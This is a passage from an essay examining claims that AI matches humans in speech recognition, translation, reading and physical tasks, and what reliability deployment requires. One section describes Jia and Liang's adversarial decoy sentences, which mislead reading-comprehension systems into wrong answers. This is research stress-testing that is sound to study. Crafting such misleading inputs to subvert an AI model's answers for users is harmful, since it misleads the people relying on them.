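In the best-known comparison of groups, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The five systems' average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%. The gap remained when the researchers compared identical short phrases from both groups, so differences in vocabulary and grammar could not fully explain it. They concluded that the training data probably included too little Black speech for the systems to handle its pronunciation and rhythm.

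An overall score can hide a gap of this kind. Suppose that a test contains 100,000 words, of which 90,000 come from group A and 10,000 from group B. A system gets 5% of group A's words wrong and 35% of group B's. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%

Now suppose that human transcribers have an 8% error rate for both groups. A press release could truthfully say that the system has reached human parity. But its transcripts for group B contain more than four times as many errors as a person would make. If a clinic installs the same system in a district where half the patients belong to group B, the overall error rate rises to 20% solely because the mix of speakers is different.

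Many groups can end up in the position of group B. Beaver's 2022 article calls the parity claims an "uncashed check" for many users and cites error rates of 78% to 89% for people with speech disorders. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which older adults read out commands for a voice assistant. The error rate was 22% for healthy participants and 27% for those with mild cognitive impairment. That difference is small compared with the gap between either group's error rate and those on standard benchmarks.

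### Invented sentences

Word error rate can also hide a kind of error that human transcribers seldom make. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In about 1% of the segments, Whisper added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these additions harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false claims about a person. The additions were somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia, who pause for longer, and Whisper seems prone to filling silence with text.

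A transcript with an invented sentence is usually worse than one with the same number of misheard words. Suppose a tenant leaves her landlord a 200-word voice message about a broken boiler. One transcript contains seven scattered mistakes, such as "a" for "the" and "boyler" for "boiler". Another gets every word right but adds "I will be moving out in June". Both contain seven errors, so both have a word error rate of 3.5%. The landlord can read past the scattered mistakes, or at least see that something went wrong and listen again. The added sentence is fluent and fits the context, so he has no reason to doubt it and may start advertising the flat to new tenants.

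Transcription errors are more dangerous when nobody keeps the recording. In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that about 30,000 clinicians were using a transcription tool based on Whisper, although OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. The tool's maker deleted the original audio for data safety, so nobody could later check a suspicious sentence against it.

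Whisper can make fewer errors than people on average and still invent text. In an experiment at the universities of Zurich and Cambridge, Patman and Chodroff played English sentences to native listeners and to several systems, with background noise and sometimes with the speaker in a face mask. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that the largest version of Whisper was significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. When people missed something, they tended to write down a fragment, whereas Whisper tended to complete the sentence with wrong information. A company choosing between people and Whisper by error rate would pick Whisper, which would probably be right for subtitles, but in a witness statement a fragment is much safer than wrong information.

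### Drive-through ordering

A drive-through combines many of these difficulties, including noise from engines and wind, passengers talking over the driver, and a range of accents. McDonald's began testing automated order-taking at ten restaurants in Chicago in 2021. Its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told investors that June that the system got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to help with about one order in five. At that rate, staff at a restaurant with 500 drive-through orders a day would have to help with about 100 of them, so an employee has to keep listening and the system saves little labour.

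IBM took over McDonald's automated order-taking technology later that year, just after IBM researchers had matched human transcribers on the CallHome calls. In June 2024, the trade magazine Restaurant Business reported that McDonald's was ending the trial and would switch the system off in more than 100 restaurants by late July. Sources told CNBC that the system had trouble with accents and dialects. McDonald's published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many failures began with a misheard word. Some may have happened when the system heard the words correctly but misunderstood the order, for example by not recognizing that "actually, make that two" referred to the fries. The trial is clear evidence of a deployment difficulty, but weaker evidence that distribution shift caused it.

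Other chains continued to use voice ordering. By August 2025, Taco Bell had it in more than 500 American drive-throughs. That month Dane Mathews, its chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use it, and that employees might handle the queue better at busy restaurants. By then, voice ordering worked in some places and at some hours, with staff nearby to take over. It was more successful than the end of the McDonald's trial might suggest, but it did not fully replace the employees who take orders.

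### How long the gap lasts

Several recent studies suggest that the gap between benchmark speech and other speech is closing. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five systems on English spoken by native speakers of six other languages. The best system got about 5% of words wrong on sentences read aloud, and another got about 6% wrong on spontaneous stories, though all the recordings came from a laboratory. *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compared Whisper with 75 human transcribers on American and Spanish-accented English and found that accents affected both to a similar degree. An accent that is as hard for people as for the system lowers the system's score without undermining a claim that it matches human performance.

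*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the pessimistic view. It compared current systems with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The systems did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better, even though earlier systems had failed on these kinds of speakers.

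For the bachelor's thesis *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) asked 20 adults to transcribe 40 short clips of speech by children aged 7 to 11. The adults had a word error rate of 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for a Google system designed for telephone speech and 18.5% for a university model. Neither system differed significantly from the adults. Parents did no better than people without children.

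As with telephone calls, the result depends on the human baseline. The adults heard each clip only once, as they would in conversation. In a small earlier trial, one person's error rate was 20.4% after a single hearing and 13.7% on a repeat of the test with up to three hearings. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but 13.7% is close to Google's score. The result therefore supports parity with a person listening live, but is weaker evidence of parity with a careful transcriber who can replay a recording. Huisman also excluded clips with distracting background noise, and 40 clips are too few to detect a modest difference. Huisman and colleagues found that their conclusions depended on whether they used the selected clips or the full collection.

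Even with these reservations, the change is large. In 2021, a Dutch system got almost half the words wrong when a wide range of speakers talked to a machine. Five years later, a commercial system did at least as well as adult listeners on children's speech to a machine. The two tests used different mixes of speakers, so the difference between their error rates doesn't measure progress exactly. But a study from 2020 or 2021 isn't evidence of what speech recognition can't do now. In this case, comparable performance on some of the neglected groups came about ten years after the first parity claim.

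Other gaps have lasted longer. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes the differences between standard and minority varieties of English as "enduring". *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) includes ten hours each of child and older-adult speech in English and Chinese, and concludes that current systems still don't handle these voices well enough. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (2026), Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg tested nine recent systems from five companies and found that updates do not always help the groups that need improvement. For most systems, differences in language proficiency and severe speech impairments now affect performance more than age or region.

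Matching human listeners is of little use when people also struggle to understand the speaker. *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) is a case study of one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria, which impairs control of the muscles used in speech. Listeners and standard systems both had average error rates above 70%, so the standard systems were roughly at parity with people but almost useless. After further training on this speaker's recordings, the systems clearly beat the listeners but still got more than 23% of words wrong, and the paper describes them only as getting closer to being useful in daily life.

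Other tasks need much less accuracy. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) notes that systems with error rates above 10% can still be very effective at estimating how fluently a child reads aloud. A school could use such a system for that purpose today, as long as it tested the system on its own pupils first.

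## What translation and reading tests measured

The third assumption is that the test measures the ability in its name. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. A test can have realistic inputs and still not measure that ability. For example, a learner driver could correctly answer every question on a written exam that uses photographs of local junctions and still be unable to park. New photographs wouldn't expose the problem, because the exam never requires anyone to drive. For a translation or reading test, a better check is to keep the same kind of text and change the task or the way judges score it.

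### How Microsoft's judges worked

Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity in Chinese-to-English translation was based on news texts, which are realistic inputs for a translation system. Hassan and colleagues took the texts from the 2017 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual comparison of translation systems. They hired 15 bilingual online workers for each round of judging. Each worker saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who weren't paying attention.

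The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0, while translations that Microsoft had ordered from a professional vendor averaged 68.5. WMT's own human translation scored 62.1, significantly worse than the machine. As in speech recognition, the result depended on which people the researchers chose for the comparison. Microsoft chose the stronger human translations because it had noticed errors in WMT's version.

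Microsoft asked workers to rate on a slider how well one English sentence matched one Chinese sentence. It didn't ask them whether the article was coherent or written in good English, though people who read the news in translation need both.

### What a tie can show

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the lack of a significant difference, so scores of 69.0 and 68.5 qualified, but this is weaker than showing that the translations were equally good. To show equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to ignore, then collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger.

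In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) calculated how often a study of a given size would miss a real difference. If human translations outscore machine translations in 56 of every 100 comparisons, a study with 55 translations of each kind would detect the difference only 19% of the time using the usual significance test, so about four in five such studies would report parity. With 385 of each kind, the test would detect it 82% of the time.

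Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system, but Graham and colleagues found that these ratings covered only 181 different sentences. Rating the same sentence nine times makes its score more dependable but does little to show how well the system translates other sentences. With 181 sentences, the chance of detecting the difference in the example is only about one in two.

Microsoft's main scores combine three rounds of judging on the same sentences. In three other rounds, which used different sentences, the human translation scored higher than the best system each time, but the difference was never statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the human translation was better, because two equally good translations would more likely have split the rounds.

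Graham and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 131 online workers, who rated sentences in the order of the original articles. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference based on about 900 sentences from each. The workers also rated about 110 whole articles from each, and the averages were 78.9 and 76.0. The human lead was nearly as large as before, but it was not significant, so it would count as parity by Microsoft's definition.

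### From sentences to articles

A translation can be bad as a whole even if each sentence is correct. Suppose a Chinese manual for a camping stove uses one word throughout for a part that English speakers might call a valve or a tap. A machine that translates each sentence separately writes "Close the valve after cooking" on one page and "If you smell gas, check the tap" on the next. A judge who sees the sentences separately has no reason to mark either down, so both get 100. But a camper who smells gas may waste time looking for a second part that doesn't exist.

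Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, while human translators could read the whole article. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the system called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In another article, it translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether such errors affected the verdict by showing professional translators Microsoft's machine and human translations side by side. Some saw the Chinese original and chose the more accurate translation, while others saw only the English and chose the better text. The table shows their choices.

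| Question and material | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| More accurate, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Better English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Better English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

In the first row, the professionals had no significant preference, which agrees with Microsoft's result. In the other three, they significantly preferred the human translation. Using professionals therefore did not by itself overturn the parity finding, but showing them whole articles did, as did asking about the quality of the English, even for single sentences. The samples were small, with four translators for each question, but the differences were large enough to detect.

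Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined how the judges' expertise and the original language of the test sentences affected comparisons of human and machine translation. Their two professional translators saw a wider gap between the human and machine versions than their three bilingual researchers did, and agreed with each other more often. About half of the Chinese test sentences came from English news that WMT had paid to have translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and they found that vocabulary was 13% more varied in the sentences originally written in Chinese. The judges ranked the human version significantly higher for those sentences, but not for the ones that had come from English.

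This last problem belongs to the second assumption, because few users need to translate a text back into the language it came from. It had a large effect on Microsoft's scores, and the near-tie in the headline was an average of two opposite results. When Graham and colleagues split the ratings by original language, the human translation led by 67.1 to 64.3 on news first written in Chinese, while the machine led by 73.8 to 70.0 on news first written in English.

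*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) also counted errors. A bilingual member of the team, who did not know which translation was which, found at least one error in 118 of 150 machine-translated sentences and in 81 of the same sentences translated by Microsoft's human translators. The machine put words in the wrong order in 17 sentences, and the human translators did so in one. A second professional translation, whose English an editor had polished, had errors in 103 sentences and left out more of the meaning than the machine did. Professional translators did not find that version significantly more accurate than the machine's. A test that used only this second translation for comparison could therefore have found parity in accuracy, even with whole articles and expert judges.

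The critics' case against this claim is strong, but the original test was still useful. Its slider scores clearly separated Microsoft's new system from the online translators of the time, which scored 54 to 56, and the method was designed for such comparisons. Hassan and colleagues also released their translations and ratings, and all of these re-evaluations relied on them. When a system beat the human translation from English to Czech at WMT in 2018, the organisers warned readers not to treat this as parity. A year later they used only texts originally written in the source language and let judges see the surrounding document, and the human translation was significantly better than the same Czech system.

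### Translation in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems have made much of this criticism outdated. For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used texts originally written in the source language, gave systems whole documents, and picked difficult passages where they had enough material. Judges, many of them professional translators, marked each error in context. For most language pairs, they then scored each passage from 0 to 100.

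The human translation was in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, matched or beat it in 10. The table shows some of the average scores, which can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the judges differed.

| Translation from English into | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
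| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The objection about small samples and ties no longer does much to support the case for human translators, since the best systems were significantly ahead of the human translations in Czech, Chinese and Russian. In Chinese, ten systems scored higher than the human translation. The contest didn't include Chinese to English, so it didn't directly retest Microsoft's claim. But systems now translate whole articles at once, so an argument from 2018 that machines can't keep an article consistent would be a poor guide to how they perform.

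The quality of the human baseline matters more than before. Kocmi and colleagues note that their professional translators' work did not necessarily go through the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation gets. The contest is therefore better evidence that AI matches ordinary commissioned translation, which many customers buy, than that it matches the most careful human work.

The judging was also imperfect. One researcher who re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents found that judges had marked correct passages as errors and missed obvious mistakes. Her own marking still put Gemini well ahead of the human translator on errors, although the human translation had slightly more passages of exceptionally natural Serbian. Scoring translations by their errors may undervalue that kind of quality. Literary texts got the highest scores of any type, but Kocmi and colleagues suggest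 that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice, which would matter to a publisher thinking of replacing a literary translator.

For translation into Maasai, the best system scored slightly higher than the human translation, but both scored below 10 out of 100. Many systems wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, and the judges agreed very little with one another. A human score that low suggests a problem with the translations, the judging or both, so matching it is not a reason to use a system.

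Automatic scores can also fail to measure translation quality. The organisers first ranked the systems with scoring software, which put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of 16 language pairs. Human judges ranked it considerably lower overall, perhaps because its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it. In Egyptian Arabic, it came first in the automatic ranking, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Systems often wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, a mistake that scoring software can easily miss.

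Language models now do some of the judging. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score translations of the 2026 WMT texts because older automatic measures no longer agree well with human judgements. Another automated judge, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), ranked machine translations that people had corrected first among the 2026 entries, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the software may give better ranks to translations that stay close to the wording of the original. Its developers say that only human judgements can settle which explanation is right. Human judges can have the same bias. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that online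 workers tended to favour literal machine translations over human ones that departed from the reference translation.

Specialised vocabulary remains a weakness. WMT (2025), which announced a separate contest on terminology, described general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, but the correct and consistent use of terms in science, finance and law as "far from being solved". The stove manual is therefore still a fair test for a company that sells stoves, even though the best systems translate news articles well.

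### Reading or matching

The January 2018 headlines about machines beating people at reading were based on SQuAD, a test in which every answer was a phrase in the Wikipedia paragraph supplied. A system could therefore score well by finding the sentence most similar to the question and taking a name, date or place from it, as the question required. The people whose answers set the human baseline may well have read the paragraph properly, but both methods receive the same score when they produce the same words.

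In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the paragraph included the fact that he left for Prague that year. After Jia and Liang added that someone called Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881, a system that had correctly answered "Prague" answered "Chicago".

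When Jia and Liang added a sentence for each question, the average partial-credit (F1) score across sixteen published systems fell from 75 to 36. The drop was this large partly because they tried several sentences per question and counted the one that lowered the score most. When they used one sentence chosen at random, the average for the four systems they studied most closely still fell from 76 to 43, while people's score fell only from 93 to 89.

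Wikipedia paragraphs rarely end with a decoy sentence, so these figures don't predict how often a system would fail in ordinary use. They are evidence of how the systems worked. The added sentences left the original answer in place and barely affected people's accuracy, so the systems' high scores must have depended heavily on matching words. Alibaba's 2018 system was too new to be among the sixteen tested, and it may have done better. But its SQuAD score alone couldn't establish that it could read, because a system that relied on matching words could also score well.

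Reading systems did worse when the text didn't answer some of the questions, a weakness that matters more in practice. Suppose a museum's web page gives the closing time of the café but not of the shop, and a visitor asks when the shop closes. A system that always has to choose a phrase from the page will probably give the café's closing time. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Pranav Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added more than 50,000 such questions to make SQuAD 2.0, and gave credit for leaving them unanswered. A strong system with an F1 score of 86 on the original test scored only 66 on the new one, where people scored about 89.

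Liang and Rajpurkar had both helped create the original SQuAD, so some of the best evidence about the test's limits came from its own makers. Because the task was narrow and scored automatically, researchers could compare hundreds of systems with little effort. Once the makers had identified a weakness, they could build the next test around it. In March 2019, only nine months after SQuAD 2.0 appeared, a system passed the human score on that test too.

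The failures of 2017 and 2018 are therefore weak evidence about how well models read now. Current models answer in their own words and work with texts far longer than a Wikipedia paragraph. The WMT results are also indirect evidence of reading, because translating a story requires keeping track of who is speaking and what pronouns refer to. The 2025 test included two chapters of a story, totaling nearly 10,000 words. Researchers who designed test sets to expose errors at WMT in 2025 found more specific weaknesses even in the best systems, which still had trouble with non-standard writing, complex sentences and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

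## How reliable a deployed system must be

A fair comparison on realistic inputs, using a test that measures what its name suggests, shows only that a system does the task about as well as people do. The fourth assumption is that this is good enough. Sometimes a much less accurate system would do. A shopkeeper who gets an email in Finnish can usually tell from a clumsy translation with several mistakes whether it is an order or a complaint, and she would never have paid a translator to find out. In other cases, human-level performance is not enough, as with the postal company's bank cards. Parity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be worth using. How reliable a system must be depends on how many chances it has to fail and how serious each failure would be.

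### Many chances to fail

Google DeepMind advertises "human-level dexterity" with complex robotic hands on *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, its product page for a model that controls robots. In November 2026 the company reported a factory trial of the model. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate.

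At that rate, the robot fails about 40 times in 1,000 attempts. If it drops a bracket and picks it up again, it loses a few seconds. But if it puts the wrong bracket in a container, someone further down the line may have to stop work and look for the right one.

The 96% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it summarises. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99.5% if the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, but only about 95% to 97% if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000. 宋 (2026), in the Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the number of attempts, their duration or the pace of the line. In the same report, the head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, says that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, which is encouraging about distribution shift. DeepMind and its partners still treat the project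 as a proof of concept, for which 96% is a good result.

Jobs with many steps need a much higher success rate at each step. If a system succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets through all n steps with probability

pⁿ

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of its 20-step jobs. At 99% per step it completes 82%, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. If the robot's 96% applied to single brackets and a container held 20 of them, the robot would fill 44% of containers without a mistake.

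Real failures are seldom independent. If they were, a robot that gets 95% of steps right on average would complete only 36% of 20-step jobs. If all its failures instead came from one job in 20, in which someone had loaded the wrong bin and every step went wrong, it would complete 95% of its jobs. But while a worker can deal with 40 failures spread over a week between other tasks, 40 in the same hour may stop the line. Copies of the same software can also fail at the same moment in every factory that uses them.

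A system that can correct its own mistakes completes far more tasks. If it makes a mistake at 5% of steps but detects and corrects four out of five mistakes, its effective failure rate is 1% per step. Over 20 steps, this raises its completion rate from 36% to 82%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed the research organisation METR's tests of AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. A simple model fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. For a 99% success rate, the tasks would have to be about a seventieth of an hour long, or under a minute. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents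 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes. He also suggests that the data may mix strong and weak participants, with failures clustered among the weak ones.

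A year later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord changed his mind about the agents, accepting Gus Hamilton's finding that every agent's risk of failure per minute declines during a task. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the simple model predicts, and worse on very short ones. By Hamilton's estimates, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about three seconds. A different curve fits the same data slightly better and makes that length 20 times longer. Ord concludes that the task lengths agents can handle with 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain". METR focuses on 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate, but few businesses could use an unsupervised agent that fails half the time.

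### What a failure costs

A simple model shows how the cost of failure sets the deployment threshold. Let V be the value of a success, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of running the system once. Let H be the net value of having a person do the task instead, after paying the person and allowing for human mistakes. If nobody reviews the system's work, each use is worth on average

pV − (1 − p)L − c

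Using the system pays when this is more than H, which means that

p > (H + c + L) / (V + L)

If V = 10, H = 4 and c = 1, a system whose failures each lose 10 has to succeed more than 75% of the time. If each failure loses 1,000, it has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. The shopkeeper with the Finnish email wouldn't have used a human translator, so H = 0, and the translation is practically free, so c is close to 0. If V is still 10 and misunderstanding the email would lose her 2, a system that conveys the right meaning more than 17% of the time is better than none.

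H depends on the human success rate. Suppose a person costs 5 per task and a human failure also loses 10. For H to be 4, the person must succeed 95% of the time, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 5 = 4. The machine breaks even at 75%, which is 20 points below parity, because it costs 4 less to run than the person. More generally, a machine that costs less than a person, and whose mistakes cost no more, is worth using at parity and often well before it.

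Matching a person's success rate is not enough when the machine's mistakes are more expensive, as Whisper's invented sentences are. A clerk copying figures from old invoices might leave a blank when she can't read one and ask a colleague, which loses 10. A machine might fill in a plausible figure that nobody questions until the company has paid it, which loses 1,000. The clerk still succeeds 95% of the time and is still worth 4 per task. A machine with the same success rate would lose 41.5 per task on average, and would need to succeed 99.5% of the time to be worth as much as the clerk.

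Human review can make a much weaker system worth using. Let a reviewer check every result at a cost of r and catch a share d of the failures, after which a person does the task from scratch. Each use is then worth

pV + (1 − p)[dH − (1 − d)L] − c − r

The table gives the system's break-even success rate if the reviewer catches 95% of failures and the other values stay the same.

| Loss from a failure | No review | Review costs 1 | Review costs 3 |
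|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 95.5% | 64% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 93% | 96% |

If review is cheap, a system that fails one time in 15 can be worth using even for the most demanding job. But if review costs 5, as much as having a person do the task, a perfect system only breaks even. The McDonald's drive-through had a similar problem, because somebody had to keep listening to every order. The threshold also depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 80% instead of 95%, the threshold for the job with the most expensive failures rises from 93% to 98%, even when review costs only 1.

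Reviewing only the difficult cases is often better, if the system can identify them. A system that would get 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong might pass 100 doubtful ones to a clerk, including 46 of those 50. It then handles the other 900 alone with four mistakes, a success rate of 99.6%, just above the threshold for unreviewed work at the highest loss. The benefit disappears if the system assigns the same confidence to its mistakes as to its correct answers.

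### Proving a low failure rate

A buyer who needs 99.9% also needs some way of knowing that a system achieves it. The easiest case to analyse is a test without any failures. If the failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. To find the rate at which the chance of a clean record is only 5%, set

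(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

According to statisticians' rule of three, n trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a robot misplaces fewer than one bracket in 1,000, a factory therefore needs about 3,000 placements without a mistake. At ten seconds each, that takes just over eight hours. One mistake during the test raises the required number of placements to about 4,700.

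Driving deaths are far too rare for this approach. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three gives

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than half a percent of that distance.

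Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. To reliably drive that far without a death, the cars would have to be much safer than human drivers.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
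|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.) Crashes and injuries happen often enough for a company to gather evidence about them in a reasonable time. It could have good evidence that its cars crash less often than people do long before it has good evidence about deaths.

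The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. One contributor to the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asks why RAND assumed only 100 cars, and calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already deployed them, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy. Kalra and Paddock therefore wanted developers to add simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies, and regulators to revise their rules as evidence came in. They still expected some uncertainty to remain.

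The same arithmetic limits what a benchmark can show. A system that answered all 10,000 questions on a test correctly would have shown a failure rate below about three in 10,000. That is low enough for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a task that a system performs a million times a day, where it would still allow up to 300 failures daily. In practice, mistakes in the answer key limit the test sooner. If a test has as many wrong labels as ImageNet, most of a very good system's apparent errors may actually be correct answers.

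The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble actual use and that the system stays the same. Three thousand placements of the same clean bracket are weak evidence of how the system will handle oily ones. After a software update, the old record is strictly evidence about the old version, and Kalra and Paddock note that verifying an improvement would itself take many millions of miles of driving.

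### Average scores and rare disasters

Benchmarks score a system's average performance, but driving and many other jobs require a system to fail catastrophically no more often than people do. Alyssa Vance argued in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) that this requirement was the main reason self-driving cars had progressed so much more slowly than systems for language and images.

Vance estimates that about one in 10 billion decisions by American drivers is fatal, assuming about one fatal crash per 100 million miles and 100 decisions per mile. The best systems on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, were about 99.9% accurate. The test could hardly measure higher accuracy, because it has only 10,000 images and a handful are ambiguous. Redwood Research, a laboratory working specifically on rare failures, had reached about 99.997% with a system that generated text, or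 one failure in about 33,000. By these figures, human drivers make fatal decisions about 300,000 times less often than Redwood's system failed.

Vance, who had worked on the AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, describes how the developers dealt with the risk of an offensive remark. They didn't let the language model compose any text, and people approved every spoken line in advance. This made the worst case much less bad without improving the model, but the system could say only what somebody had thought of beforehand.

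An average score does leave out the rare failures that matter most, but the figure of one in 10 billion makes people look more accurate than they are. It counts only deaths, and a death usually requires a mistake that nobody corrects in time and a collision bad enough to kill, whereas a misread digit is a simple mistake. Commenters on Vance's post objected that drivers make few life-or-death decisions and can correct most of their wrong ones with another decision. For example, drivers might make one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, with all but one in 100,000 of these ending harmlessly because the driver brakes, another driver swerves or the car's structure absorbs the impact. That would also result in one death per 100 million miles. But at 100 decisions per mile, the drivers would be making a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 decisions, only about three times better than Redwood's system.

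Road statistics support the objection, because the death rate has fallen much faster than human nature could have changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) reports that American deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 5.5 to 3.2 in the first decade of federal safety oversight. Kalra and Paddock report a further fall from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and attribute much of it to better vehicle design. Regulation and design don't explain the whole decline, since the sharpest drops since 1970 coincided with recessions. Still, Vance's method would imply that drivers are now about five times as reliable as they were half a century earlier, which few people would claim. Some road planners now take human error for granted. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) describes designing the transport system so that drivers' mistakes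 don't kill anyone.

Some of these protections, such as crash barriers, help self-driving cars as much as they help human drivers. The fair comparison is therefore between deaths per mile for people and for machines on the same roads, and a machine can do well in it without getting 9,999,999,999 out of 10 billion decisions right. But many other safeguards developed around the mistakes that people make. A colleague can see that a surgeon is exhausted, and other drivers keep their distance from a car that is weaving. There may be no such warning before a machine fails, particularly if it was driving perfectly a second earlier.

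The human average is itself a questionable standard. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, though not always the cause. A self-driving car that only matched the average American driver would therefore be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. It might still save lives by taking drinkers home from bars, but more people might die if it replaced careful taxi drivers.

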